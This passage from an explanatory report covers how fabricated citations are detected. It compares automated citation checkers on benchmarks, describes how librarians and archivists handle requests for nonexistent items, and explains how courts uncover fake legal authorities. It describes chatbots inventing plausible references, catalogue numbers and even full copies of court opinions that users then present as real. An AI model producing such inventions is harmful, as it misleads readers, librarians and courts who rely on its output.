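Even CiteAnchor, which has the lowest false alarm rate here, would be wrong in about 11 of every 12 flags at that rate of fabrication. Both specialized checkers were tested by the teams that built them, so independent results may be worse. Tong and colleagues found that CiteAudit caught 95% of the fakes with Gemini 3 Flash as its underlying model, but 77% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

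CiteAnchor identifies whether a citation refers to a paper, a book or a web page, then searches databases suited to that type. It compares the details one at a time and treats missing details differently from contradictory ones. For example, if a database record has no venue, it neither confirms nor contradicts the cited one. A preprint and its published version may also have different years without either being wrong. CiteAnchor uses fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest.

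This handling of the evidence accounts for much of the improvement. When Tong and colleagues gave the model the same search results but asked for a single overall judgment, the F1 score, which combines recall and precision, fell by 19.8 points.

In this test, "fake" includes real works that were cited incorrectly. Tong and colleagues traced 252 of the 423 fakes they examined to a real work, and in 185 of those only the author names were wrong. The figures therefore measure how well a checker finds both badly cited works and invented ones.

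Some tests contain only fabricated references, so they cannot measure false alarms. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, reports that a checker called CiteTracer labelled 929 of 957 fabricated references from rejected conference papers as hallucinated (97%). The set contained no real references, so a program that flagged every reference would have scored 100%.

### Why one missing record is weak evidence

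*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested 13 checkers on real and false references to machine learning papers. Most of the false references were made by altering real ones or prompting a model to invent them. The checkers wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 70.2% of the real references. A simple DOI lookup had the lowest false alarm rate but caught only 22% of the false references. Claude Opus 4.7, working from memory without a search tool, caught 91% of the false references and wrongly flagged 15% of the real ones.

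Search tools helped the models catch more false references but did not reduce false alarms. GPT-5.1 caught 84% of the false references from memory and 97% when it could query Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. Its false alarm rate rose from 41% to 48%, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one index had no match. Each index lacks many real papers, so a checker that consults more indexes is more likely to find one with no record of a real paper.

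Kim and colleagues isolated this effect by applying different rules to the same search results from those three indexes.

| Rule | False references caught | Real references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any index has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if fewer than half have a match | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if no index has a match | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The strictest rule misses most of the false references because many pair a real title with the wrong authors or venue, and the search still finds a match. To catch these, a checker also has to look for contradictions between the reference and the matching record. The team's program, bibtex-updater, does both and caught 82.0% of the false references, with a false alarm rate of 5.1%.

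Results improved further when Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could run its own lookups, checked only the references that bibtex-updater could not decide on. Together they caught 99.0% of the fabricated references and flagged 3.7% of the real ones. Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the test, so they treat these figures as a best case. Even at these rates, only about one flag in 20 would be correct if 0.2% of references were fabricated.

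The ranking depends on whether real works cited with wrong details count as fabrications. If they do not, bibtex-updater alone does better than the combination, because the combination flags more of these works.

False alarm rates are also unstable. Rewording the prompt changed a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of the real references in May and 15.4% of the same references in September, though the model's name had not changed. Newer papers are especially prone to false alarms. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of real papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which probably appeared too late for its training data. A conference would therefore do well to check a published rate against its own submissions before relying on it.

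Some false alarms would occur even with a better search. ICLR, a machine learning conference, reported in its retrospective on the 2026 review process that its checker had a "significant false positive rate". For example, the checker flagged a real paper whose title the citing authors had translated into English. A search for the translated title may find nothing even if the index has the paper.

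A publisher's own data can also be wrong. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references from the ACM's digital library whose authors did not seem to match the cited work. In 229 of them, the printed paper was correct and only the library's machine-readable reference list was wrong, often because it dropped "et al." or changed the list of authors. Another 188 were acceptable variants of real references. References taken from a publisher's database instead of a PDF therefore still need to be checked against the paper itself.

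### How legal checkers perform

The main test for legal checkers is LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short legal texts compiled by Liu and colleagues. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and planted errors of their five types in half of them. The other 300 are statements by language models about what a case decided, and only 42 of these are correct.

The team tested checkers on 390 of the texts. GPT-5 could look up citations in CourtListener, read opinions and search the web, using up to 30 steps per text. The first results came out in May 2026. A later revision changed some of them considerably and added Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8.

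| Measure | GPT-5, May version | GPT-5, revised | Claude Code, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent cases caught | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name mismatches caught | 97.1% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Misquotes caught | 82.6% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented cases caught | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong pincites caught | 18.2% | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| All errors caught | 82.8% | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Share of flags correct | 47.6% | 40.8% | 76.1% |

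The perfect score on non-existent cases is less impressive because the team cited law report series that do not exist, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", and a lookup can reject an unknown series immediately. The test therefore leaves out fabrications like "Varghese" in *Mata v. Avianca*, which was cited to a real series.

GPT-5 found most errors, but more than half of its flags were wrong. About a quarter of the citations in the full set contained an error, and the share of correct flags would be lower in filings with fewer errors. Claude Code raised fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors.

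#### Why wrong pincites escape

A wrong pincite is hard to catch because everything else in the citation is right. For example, the team changed "830 F.3d at 514" to "830 F.3d at 511", which is a page of the same opinion. A checker has to know where each printed page begins, and those page breaks come from commercial publishers' editions. Liu and colleagues explain that for many cases only the subscription services Westlaw and LexisNexis have the page numbers. In the revised test, 19.9% of the opinions the checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

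One brief quoted two phrases from the Supreme Court decision *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* and cited pages 608–09. GPT-5 found the opinion and confirmed both phrases, but its copy had no page markers. Even after a web search turned up documents with some of the page numbers, GPT-5 left the page citation unconfirmed and did not flag it. This avoided a false alarm, but a checker that treats missing page numbers this way will also miss wrong page citations.

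In their summary for general readers, Liu and colleagues attribute the 18.2% to lack of access rather than the model's ability. The revised results suggest both matter. With similar free sources, the open model Qwen3.6-27B caught 50.9% of wrong pincites, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 18.9% and Claude Code caught 3.6%. These figures are rough, since GPT-5's 52.8% has a margin of error of 16 percentage points.

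#### Real cases that the free database lacks

Gaps in free databases also cause false alarms. The revised test contained 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%.

When CourtListener had no match for a citation, the better checkers looked elsewhere before deciding whether it was real. For example, CourtListener had no match for *Walters v. Benedict College*, cited by its Westlaw number, 2006 WL 644442. GPT-5 searched the web and found a federal court document that cited the case with the same number, so it accepted the citation. Claude Code often looked for the opinion itself instead, which can show that the case exists but not that the Westlaw number is right.

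These searches take time, and GPT-5 often wasted steps repeating lookups that had already failed. Of the missed errors that Liu and colleagues analyzed, 36.7% occurred because GPT-5 reached the 30-step limit before verifying the citation. Half of the excerpts had at most two case citations, while the longest brief the team collected had over 1,000.

Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes Mellea-LRC, a newer open-source program that checks whether a cited case exists and whether it supports the text. The developers tried it on 26 court filings, at about eight minutes each. The announcement gives no error rates, so the program can't yet be compared with other checkers. All 26 filings contained false citations, so the trial can't show how often the program would wrongly flag a citation in a filing that had no false ones.

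## Libraries and archives: requests for items that do not exist

Librarians usually encounter a fabricated citation because somebody wants to read the item. A student asks a chatbot for sources, picks a promising title, cannot find the full text and asks the library for it. *What is an AI hallucination?*, a help page from San Diego State University's library, notes that fabrications often surface this way.

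Requests for items that do not exist go to either the reference desk or the interlibrary loan office. Reference librarians help readers, in person or by email and chat, work out what an item is and where to get it. Interlibrary loan staff look for another library that holds the item and ask for a copy or a loan. Both could once assume that a cited item existed. In WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references*, Emilia Marcyk, who heads reference services at Michigan State University Libraries, recalls being fairly certain of this before ChatGPT, even when an item was hard to get.

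A search can now also fail because no library in the world has the item. The Library of Virginia, the state's library and archive, faced this problem early. *The Case of the Phantom Article* (Schneider, 2023) describes a researcher's request for a journal article that puzzled staff there in June 2023.

### How common the requests are

The most quoted figure comes from Sarah Falls, the same library's chief of researcher engagement, who estimated in December 2025 that ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email. Vergano reports in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* that some of these questions contain fabricated citations to both published works and unique historical documents.

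The 15% is an estimate of the share of emailed questions that ChatGPT wrote, not the share with a fabricated citation, which is unknown. It would include a question about a real land record if the reader used ChatGPT to word it, but leave out a question that the reader wrote unaided with a fabricated citation pasted from a chatbot. Vergano gives no method for the estimate, and people often misjudge whether a machine wrote a text. Popular Science's *Librarians can't keep up with bad AI* repeated the figure but applied it to all the reference questions that Falls's staff receive, not only those sent by email.

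Surveys have not produced a count either. The Library Freedom Project, which trains library workers on the ethics of technology, collected 555 responses from library workers in September and October 2025. In *Using Stories from the Library Community to Build AI Policy*, Wilson (2026) reports that respondents mentioned readers asking about "AI citations or books" as one effect of AI on their daily work. The preliminary results do not show how many mentioned this or how often it happened. The group also campaigns against uncritical use of AI, so its survey probably attracted people who share its concerns.

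*Call for Participation* (Laird, Marrese and Williams, 2025) invited interlibrary loan staff and reference librarians to report their experiences with requests for nonexistent articles, with a separate questionnaire for each group. The surveys closed in September 2025, but the team does not appear to have published any results.

The remaining evidence consists of librarians' accounts. Ojala (2026) expected requests for nonexistent articles to decline as the problem became better known, but *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem* reports that they kept coming. Emory University's *Check Your Sources* reports an increase in such requests at its health sciences library. In *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, Jinio and Lastimosa analyzed only 19 Reddit comments, in which library workers described much of their work as verifying and repairing what AI had produced. These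 accounts agree that the requests are a continuing problem, but they cannot show how large it is, because librarians who receive no such requests have little reason to write about them.

Interlibrary loan records may already contain better data. An office could count the requests it closed because staff could not find the cited item, and compare that number with counts from years before 2022. The comparison is needed because readers have always brought in misspelled and incomplete citations.

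A test by medical librarians gives some idea of the citations readers bring to libraries. In August and September 2024, 13 librarians from ten Massachusetts institutions asked six chat tools, mostly in free versions, for articles on two medical topics. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026) reports that 81% of the different citations from ChatGPT were fabricated, along with 73% of Copilot's, 72% of Gemini's and 40% of Claude's. The rate was 6.5% for Perplexity, which is built around web search, and zero for OpenEvidence. These percentages are a poor guide to chatbots in late 2026, because newer models have replaced most of the versions tested and the librarians counted any citation they could not match as fabricated.

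Every fabricated title in the test looked relevant to the topic, so a librarian could not identify a fake from its wording. The tools also rarely gave the same fabricated citation to two different people. Most such requests are therefore likely to be new to the librarian, and a list of known fakes would seldom help.

### The summer reading list of 2025

In 2025, special editions of the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried a summer reading list that a freelance writer had produced with AI and not checked. Gizmodo's *Librarians Aren't Hiding Secret Books From You That Only AI Knows About* recounts that ten of the 15 books did not exist, although the list credited them to real authors.

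Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, told 404 Media that readers had been asking for nonexistent books since late 2022. The problem grew worse that summer, when people came in looking for the titles on the list. Many of them may never have used a chatbot. They had seen the titles in a newspaper and reasonably assumed the books existed.

Because the titles were repeated, once a librarian had established that one was fabricated, colleagues could answer the next reader without another search. Libraries could also have counted the requests exactly by searching their records for the ten titles. No such count seems to exist, so Kristan's account is the main evidence of how the list affected libraries.

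### The librarian's search routine

Library guides and librarians' accounts describe similar steps for finding a cited item, although few include all of them. For a journal article, the librarian searches for the exact title and then checks the journal's contents page. WorldCat is more useful for books. The author's publication list can help with either. Finally, the librarian asks the reader where the citation came from.

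#### Exact title

Bon Secours Memorial College of Nursing advises students to search library databases by title and then compare the authors, volume and issue with those in the citation. Putting the title in quotation marks makes most databases search for the whole phrase, so fewer similar titles appear. The medical librarians in Ettien's team searched PubMed, the named journal and the web before they declared a citation fabricated.

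Some medical librarians also search Google Scholar for the exact title. Ojala warns that this is not foolproof, and Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes a Scholar entry for a paper that does not exist.

A search for the exact title will also miss a real article if the reader copied the title wrongly. Bond University recommends trying different combinations of details, such as the author with the year or the author with the subject. These searches can find an article even if one part of the citation is wrong.

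#### The journal's contents page

The contents page of the cited issue gives stronger evidence than an index. Indexes omit many real articles, but a contents page should list everything in the issue. If the article is not there, at least one detail of the citation must be wrong. Marek's guide for students at Purdue Global uses the contents page as a second check after looking up the DOI.

A white paper on workplace automation cited a study that does not exist, "Peterson et al. (2024)", and attributed it to a real journal, the *Journal of Organizational Psychology*. LLRX's *How to Spot AI Hallucinations Like a Reference Librarian* reports that 31 of the white paper's 47 citations were fabricated.

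Some citations contain issue or page numbers that are impossible for the journal. Olympic College's *AI Literacy* gives the example of a citation to issue 5 of a journal that publishes four issues a year. If a journal numbers its pages continuously through each volume, an article in issue 3 cannot start on page 5. A librarian can spot these errors in seconds, but people make them too, and the article may turn up in a different issue, so the librarian also needs the title search.

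If the journal is unfamiliar, UAGC Library suggests searching for its name in the library's collection and then online. Walters and Wilder found that chatbots usually name real journals, but Vergano mentions an invented one, the "Journal of International Relief".

#### WorldCat

For a book, Kristan first searches the local catalogue by title and then WorldCat, which combines the catalogues of libraries around the world. In beSpacific's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*, which reprints part of the 404 Media report, Kristan says that a title found in neither could be a zine (a small self-published magazine), a broadcast or something else that libraries do not usually catalogue. Kristan is more suspicious when the missing title is supposedly an ordinary book by a well-known author, since at least one library would probably own it.

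Kristan sometimes traces such a title to Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service, which also sells AI-generated books. The item then exists, but no library has catalogued it. The reader may decide not to buy it after learning where it came from.

#### The author's publication list

The librarian can also look for the item on the author's website, on a university profile or in Google Scholar. The librarian has to find the cited work itself, not just the author, because fabricated references often credit real, prolific scientists.

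Some library guides also treat common author names as a warning sign. UAGC Library tells students to be suspicious of authors such as "Smith, J.", and Olympic College mentions "John Smith" and "Linda Jones". This is a weak clue, because many real researchers have common surnames and many fabricated references borrow distinctive ones.

Publication lists contain errors too. Ojala says ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers, keeps sending queries about an article that Ojala wrote but the site lists under the wrong title. In an older case, someone who did not know Czech mistook the title of an 1887 paper on dysentery for its author. Scholars cited "O. Uplavici" until a correction in 1938. A librarian who searched for other work by "O. Uplavici" would have found no such author, although the paper was real and Jaroslav Hlava had written it.

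#### Asking the reader

If these searches fail, the librarian asks where the citation came from. Futurism describes a librarian who searched for three items on a student's list, found none and asked where the student had found it. The student had copied the list from Google's AI summary.

Asking at the start would have saved those three searches. Bond University's guide to incomplete references places this question early, because the person who supplied the reference may know what type of item it is. However, a reader with a genuine citation may take an early question as an accusation.

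Knowing where a reader found a citation does not always establish whether the item exists. Readers may not realize that a search engine's summary is AI-generated, and the people who asked for books from the summer reading list could truthfully name a newspaper as their source. A published article is no guarantee either, since Retraction Watch reported that a hospital librarian could not find 12 of the 14 references in one. Chatbots also cite real works, so a librarian cannot assume that an item from a chatbot is fabricated. The librarian can still use the reader's answer to decide how much further to search.

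### Why a missing archival record proves less

Glynn (2025), in *Guarding against artificial intelligence–hallucinated citations*, points out that it is usually trivial to prove that a real reference exists, but slow or impossible to prove that a fabricated one does not. A librarian can stop searching after one good match, but however many searches fail, the item could still exist somewhere else.

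Librarians can come close to proving that a journal article was never published. The journal printed or posted many copies of each issue, several indexes probably cover it, and the contents page shows what the issue contained. An archival document such as a letter may exist in a single copy. Only the archive that holds it can confirm that it exists, and no publisher's list shows what the archive should hold. Archives also often catalogue a whole box or folder rather than each sheet, so a genuine letter may have no catalogue entry of its own. Falls told Vergano that for her staff it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist".

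The strength of the evidence depends on how often the same search would miss a genuine item. Suppose that a share *p* of doubtful requests are for fabricated items, that the search misses a share *m* of the genuine ones, and that it never finds a match for a fabricated one. After a failed search, the chance that the item is fabricated is:

Suppose that half of all doubtful requests are for fabricated items, and that a search never finds a match for one of these. If a search for journal articles misses 2% of the genuine ones, an article that isn't found is 98% likely to be fabricated. If an archive's catalogue omits 40% of its genuine documents, a document that isn't found is only 71% likely to be fabricated. These figures are invented, but they show why an archivist has good reason to be less confident than a librarian that an item they can't find is fabricated.

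In December 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose archives historians use heavily, published *Important notice*, a public warning that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and whole platforms. An archive can easily rule out an invented platform because it knows which ones it runs, but an invented catalogue number takes more work to rule out if it follows the archive's real numbering.

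According to the notice, a reference may lead nowhere because the citation is incomplete, another institution holds the document, or a chatbot made the reference up. The notice advises readers to look into the administrative history of a doubtful reference, which can mean tracing which office created the records and how archivists later arranged them. ICRC's *Digitization of archives* adds that archivists sometimes remove genuine records from public access, so a reader may be unable to see a document that exists.

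The notice is evidence that fabricated references concern a major archive, but it does not give the number of requests. Chatbots can indicate that no information exists, although they do so unreliably, so the notice overstates the problem when it says that they cannot and that they always produce an answer. Ojala describes a January 2026 test in which a journalist asked three chatbots to define an invented idiom about ketchup and mustard. ChatGPT and Gemini supplied a meaning, while Claude declined.

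### Explaining the result, and why some readers disbelieve it

Librarians can rarely prove that an item does not exist, so a careful answer describes the search. Marcyk tells readers, "If this were a real article, here's where I'd expect to find it", and adds that it isn't there. The reader can then check the same contents page or catalogue. Describing the search is more persuasive than saying flatly that the article is fake, and it allows for the possibility that the citation contains a mistake. Kristan also tells readers who used a chatbot that it probably made up the title.

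Gizmodo reports Falls's impression that people often do not believe librarians who tell them a record does not exist. The ICRC tells readers that a missing reference does not mean it is withholding information, probably because some readers suspect it is.

Alison Macrina, director of the Library Freedom Project, told 404 Media that readers were trusting their preferred chatbots more. Librarians had described some readers who grew defensive when staff questioned a chatbot's recommendations, and others who treated the librarians on the library's chat service as if they were robots. Wilson's summary of the survey also lists readers who dismiss the chat service as AI.

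This evidence comes from librarians, not readers, and probably overrepresents memorable arguments. The same survey also mentions readers who distrust AI and complain about AI tools in search engines and library resources.

A reader who is told that a cited item does not exist can reasonably doubt it. The citation has a named author, a familiar journal and exact page numbers, and for most of the reader's life a reference with those details almost always led to something real. When a library could not find an item in the past, it usually just did not own a copy, and interlibrary loan often solved the problem. The reader may therefore hear "it doesn't exist" as "we can't find it." Readers may also suspect an archive of withholding the item, because archives do restrict some records.

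### What libraries have changed

Falls told Vergano that the Library of Virginia would start asking researchers to vet their sources before sending a request and to disclose whether a source came from AI. The library would also probably tell them that staff could spend only a limited time verifying information.

A request form that asks whether a citation came from a chatbot lets staff find this out at the start of the routine instead of the end. They can then check the contents page before they contact other libraries. Readers may not know where the citation came from, or may not want to admit it, so an unticked box is weak evidence that the citation is genuine.

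Time limits protect staff from open-ended searches, but they also affect genuine requests, because an uncatalogued letter may take as long to find as a fabricated one takes to rule out. Staff who stop at the limit should report the search as unfinished, just as a checking program should distinguish "not checked" from "not found".

Formal AI policies were still uncommon in libraries in late 2025. In the Library Freedom Project's survey, 17.9% of respondents said their library had an AI policy, 24.4% said it was working on one and 57.9% said it had none. These policies cover the library's use of AI in general, so a library that has one may still have no rule for fabricated citations.

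Teaching is the most common response. *Did you know?*, a 2026 conference presentation, describes a community college where librarians were spending more and more time on fabricated citations at the reference desk and in classes. They made a campus-wide public service announcement, which they say raised awareness. At Smith College, *Is this citation real?* (Quiroz and Gowen, 2026) uses a short video to teach students how to tell genuine citations from fabricated ones.

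Librarians disagree about whether better prompts help. Emory's librarians advise researchers to ask the chatbot for web addresses or PubMed identifiers, which lead to records in the PubMed database. SDSU Library says there is no evidence that better questions solve the problem. Identifiers make a citation quicker to check, but a chatbot can invent them too, as GPT-4o did with DOIs in a test by Linardon and colleagues.

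The Massachusetts test offers a little evidence on whether asking for real articles helps. The testers asked for "real" articles in a standard citation format in their second prompt but not in their first. Counting repeated citations, the fabricated share fell from 81% to 57% for ChatGPT and from 42% to 13% for Claude, but rose from 37% to 49% for Copilot and from 55% to 82% for Gemini. The two prompts also covered different topics, so the test cannot isolate the effect of the wording, but it does not support the idea that asking for real articles reliably produces them.

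None of these libraries has published data on whether its teaching reduced the number of requests. Bon Secours's advice depends least on the chatbot. It tells students to find, download and read the full article before they cite it. A student who has the full text doesn't need a librarian to confirm that the article exists, and can check whether it supports the claim.

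## Courts: who finds fabricated authorities, and how

Lawyers call the decisions and statutes they cite "authorities". Several people could notice a fabricated one before it affects a ruling. Every lawyer who signs the filing, including co-counsel, should check the authorities it cites. The opponent receives a copy and can usually reply. The court's copy goes first to the clerk's office and later to the judge and the judge's law clerks. Unlike librarians, judges can order whoever cited a source to produce it.

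In *Mata v. Avianca*, the plaintiff's lawyers, whose research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions, used ChatGPT to research a reply to the airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim. Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the citations. According to Charlotin's database of such rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the plaintiff's lawyers at first stood by the cases and filed what they presented as copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written the copies too, and they cited more cases that did not exist. Judge Castel penalized the lawyers partly for defending the cases instead of withdrawing them.

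### The lawyers who sign

In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it. In June 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi penalized four lawyers who had signed filings without making that inquiry in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees. The two sides had cited six non-existent cases, four in the city's filings and two in the plaintiff's.

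Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the filings and a Mississippi lawyer as local counsel, as the court's rules require. Kathleen Wilson, for the plaintiff, used an AI program called First Drafts to write a brief, and told the court she had not known that AI could invent cases. Judge Sharion Aycock did not believe her. Kathryn Williams, for the city, relied on research software, and the judge found she knew it was not designed for Mississippi law. Her firm's policy required lawyers to verify the software's output.

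The local lawyers did not check the citations either. Shauncey Ridgeway discussed drafts with Wilson but did not look up the cases. Mark McClinton had let Williams sign earlier filings for him without reading them, and he did not read these filings when the automatic notice arrived. Neither knew that their co-counsel used AI.

After the court raised the problem, Ridgeway reviewed everything the plaintiff had filed since the case reached Mississippi. She found a fabricated quotation, other misstatements of law and a second citation of one of the fake cases. The signature on a filing is supposed to certify that this check was done before it was filed.

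Wilson apologized at a hearing in January 2026. In March she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited non-existent cases and statutes, again without checking what the AI had written.

Courts differ on how much to blame local counsel. Judge Aycock fined both local lawyers and removed them from the case. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which local counsel said the brief had arrived at the last minute. The magistrate judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only the other two.

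### The opponent

The opposing lawyer has the strongest motive to look for false citations, because exposing one can damage the other side's argument and credibility. In a New York mortgage foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the lender's lawyer noticed that the defendant's opening brief cited six cases that did not exist. The defendant's side blamed citation or formatting errors and then cited more fake cases, even in the reply brief where it admitted "a serious error". In total, the appeal papers contained 23 fake citations.

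An opponent also found false citations in a filing by the large New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell in April 2026. A large firm's bigger staff does not guarantee that anyone will check a brief.

In *Withers*, neither side noticed the other's fake cases, and all four lawyers learned of the problem from the court's order. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, one side's briefs contained many fabricated quotations from real cases. The opposing lawyer, Michael Yadegari, also learned of them from the court. He told the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, that he had not checked the citations because "I was too busy writing my own appeal briefs."

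McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State's First Published Opinion* explains that the court refused to award costs or sanctions to Yadegari's side, partly because he had not noticed or reported the fabrications. Currier (2026) quotes an *ABA Journal* report that more judges are expressing frustration with lawyers who fail to notice an opponent's false citations.

Expecting the opponent to check every citation makes the opponent's client pay for extra work, because a lawyer can often answer an argument without reading every case behind it. Many opponents also have no lawyer and no subscription to a legal database.

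### The clerk's office, law clerks and judges

The clerk's office and a judge's law clerks do different jobs. The clerk's office receives filings, collects fees and enters documents on the docket, the court's list of everything filed in a case. Its staff do not normally research the law. Law clerks, usually lawyers early in their careers, do research and write drafts for a judge. Liu and colleagues describe reviewing filings and verifying legal arguments as part of a law clerk's work.

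A law clerk may therefore be the first person at the court to look up a cited case, though published orders rarely reveal this. The order in *Withers* mentions only "the Court", which could not locate the authorities while reviewing the briefs on two motions. The court then told the lawyers to supply copies of the cases. By the time it ruled on sanctions, it had put the lawsuit on hold and cancelled the trial.

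The court is sometimes the last possible check. An opponent normally has no scheduled chance to answer an appellant's reply brief. Heather Hersh filed such a brief in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Her law firm was challenging a lower court's penalty for failing to investigate a client's claims. About three months later, the appeals court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in the brief.

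In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) lists 15 false quotations that Hersh's brief attributed to court decisions and one it attributed to the opponent's brief. Hersh also cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as a decision that reversed a penalty, when it had affirmed one. Almost all the cited sources were real, so checking that they existed would not have caught these errors. The court had to compare the brief with the text of the decisions. Elrod writes that AI errors now often take this form, and that wholly invented cases are easier to recognize.

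Hersh first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. When the court asked for details, she named several legal databases. The judges checked the case summaries on three of them, CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw, and found none of the false quotations. Hersh admitted using AI only when asked directly, and said it had merely helped her organize her arguments. The court rejected this and concluded that AI had written much or all of the brief. Elrod added that a more candid answer would probably have brought a smaller penalty.

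The false "Varghese" opinion in *Mata* listed Patrick Higginbotham, a judge of this court, as a panel member. A judge's name therefore gives no more assurance that an opinion is real than a plausible page number does.

Liu and colleagues document that courts have repeatedly said opponents, law clerks and judges are poorly placed to check citations that the filer should have checked. One limit is time, since a judge with a heavy caseload cannot look up every authority. Saxena (2026) reports in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* that panelists at a Stanford conference described state judges who handle more than 100 cases on some mornings.

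### Rulings that adopted false citations

Trial judges often sign orders that a lawyer has drafted, and a fabricated case can enter a ruling this way. This happened in a California dispute in which Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of a dog, Kyra, who lived with his former partner, Leslie Munoz. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) traces how the false citations passed from one side to the other and then to the court.

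In a family court dispute between Munoz and Torres, Munoz's side cited two cases that did not exist. Torres's lawyer did not notice and, after Torres lost, submitted a proposed order that repeated them. Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* reports that a commissioner signed the order with the fake cases still in it.

Torres appealed, and in March 2026 the appeals court agreed that the trial court had "erred by citing and relying in material part on fictional cases", as quoted in ABA Journal's *Appeals court upholds trial order citing fake cases*. It upheld the order anyway, because Torres's own side had drafted the order and did not object until much later. A party can therefore lose the right to challenge fabricated cases by failing to notice them in time.

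*It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) describes a Georgia appeal with a different outcome, in which the court set aside what appeared to be the first known ruling in favor of someone who seemed to have relied on fabricated AI citations. In both cases the error became public because somebody appealed. Most trial court rulings are never appealed, so other orders may contain fabricated cases that nobody has noticed.

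In *Citation Laundering* (2026), Mixon, a California appeals court attorney, uses the title phrase to describe how fake cases gain legitimacy as they pass through genuine legal documents. Readers have more reason to trust citations in a signed order than in a lawyer's brief.

Judges can also introduce false citations. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports fake citations in documents from judges, district attorneys and other lawyers. Saxena reports that more than 60% of federal judges have used AI at least once, but that figure covers any use, not only legal research.

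Barmann (2026), a supervising judge in California, says in *Don't sign blind* that trial courts used to assume that the authorities lawyers cited existed. The *Campos* court warned judges to verify authorities before signing an order. This is easier for a short order with two citations than for a long brief with hundreds.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database held 2,334 cases in November 2026. Its coverage is strongest for the United States, where court information is easier to obtain, so differences in case counts between countries partly reflect how open their courts are.

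An entry in the database usually requires a ruling in which a court found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI. An opponent's accusation is not enough. The database therefore leaves out a fabricated citation if nobody noticed it, if the lawyer withdrew it before the court commented, if the judge ignored it without explanation, or if the case settled before a judge wrote anything.

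The total also differs from the number of fabricated citations, because each entry covers one case, however many false authorities it involved. For *Mata*, the database lists at least six non-existent decisions in its summary and ten fabricated authorities in its category column, while Elrod wrote in an opinion that the brief cited seven. Some entries involve other invented material, such as a fable co-written with ChatGPT that a lawyer in Brazil attached to a request to join an election case.

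Charlotin makes some exceptions to his rules. He includes some rulings where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and says that including them is a judgment call. One early entry, from Manchester, England, comes from a news report, and he notes that it is unclear whether a formal decision exists.

It is often hard to prove that AI was responsible. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer could not explain them but denied that generative AI had written that part of the brief. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) notes that the court did not determine where the cases came from, yet a database run by Axis Intelligence listed generative AI as the system involved. The lawyer's denial does not rule out AI either.

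The barrister Matthew Lee's smaller database, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 British cases in October. It counts suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, so its total may not match the number of British entries in Charlotin's database.

Charlotin's database has no column for who found the error. Individual orders show that opponents and courts each find some fabrications and miss others, but they cannot establish which finds more.

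### Who files fabricated authorities

Most of the cases involve people without lawyers, as Hicks notes. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, downloaded the US entries in October 2025 and found 160 cases involving self-represented litigants. After removing a duplicate and two misclassified cases, she had 114 involving lawyers or paralegals. Self-represented litigants therefore made up about 58% of the two groups combined.

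These litigants have a harder time checking what a chatbot produces. They usually lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent cases, according to Liu and colleagues. The US federal courts' records system charges by the page, and commercial services may charge up to $100 per query. CourtListener is free but incomplete. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, and one Ontario tribunal remarked that checking whether a case exists there takes only "a simple search".

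Most of the cases involving lawyers come from very small practices. Pfefferkorn counted 129 firms and government offices in the 114 cases, because some filings involved more than one.

| Type of practice | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
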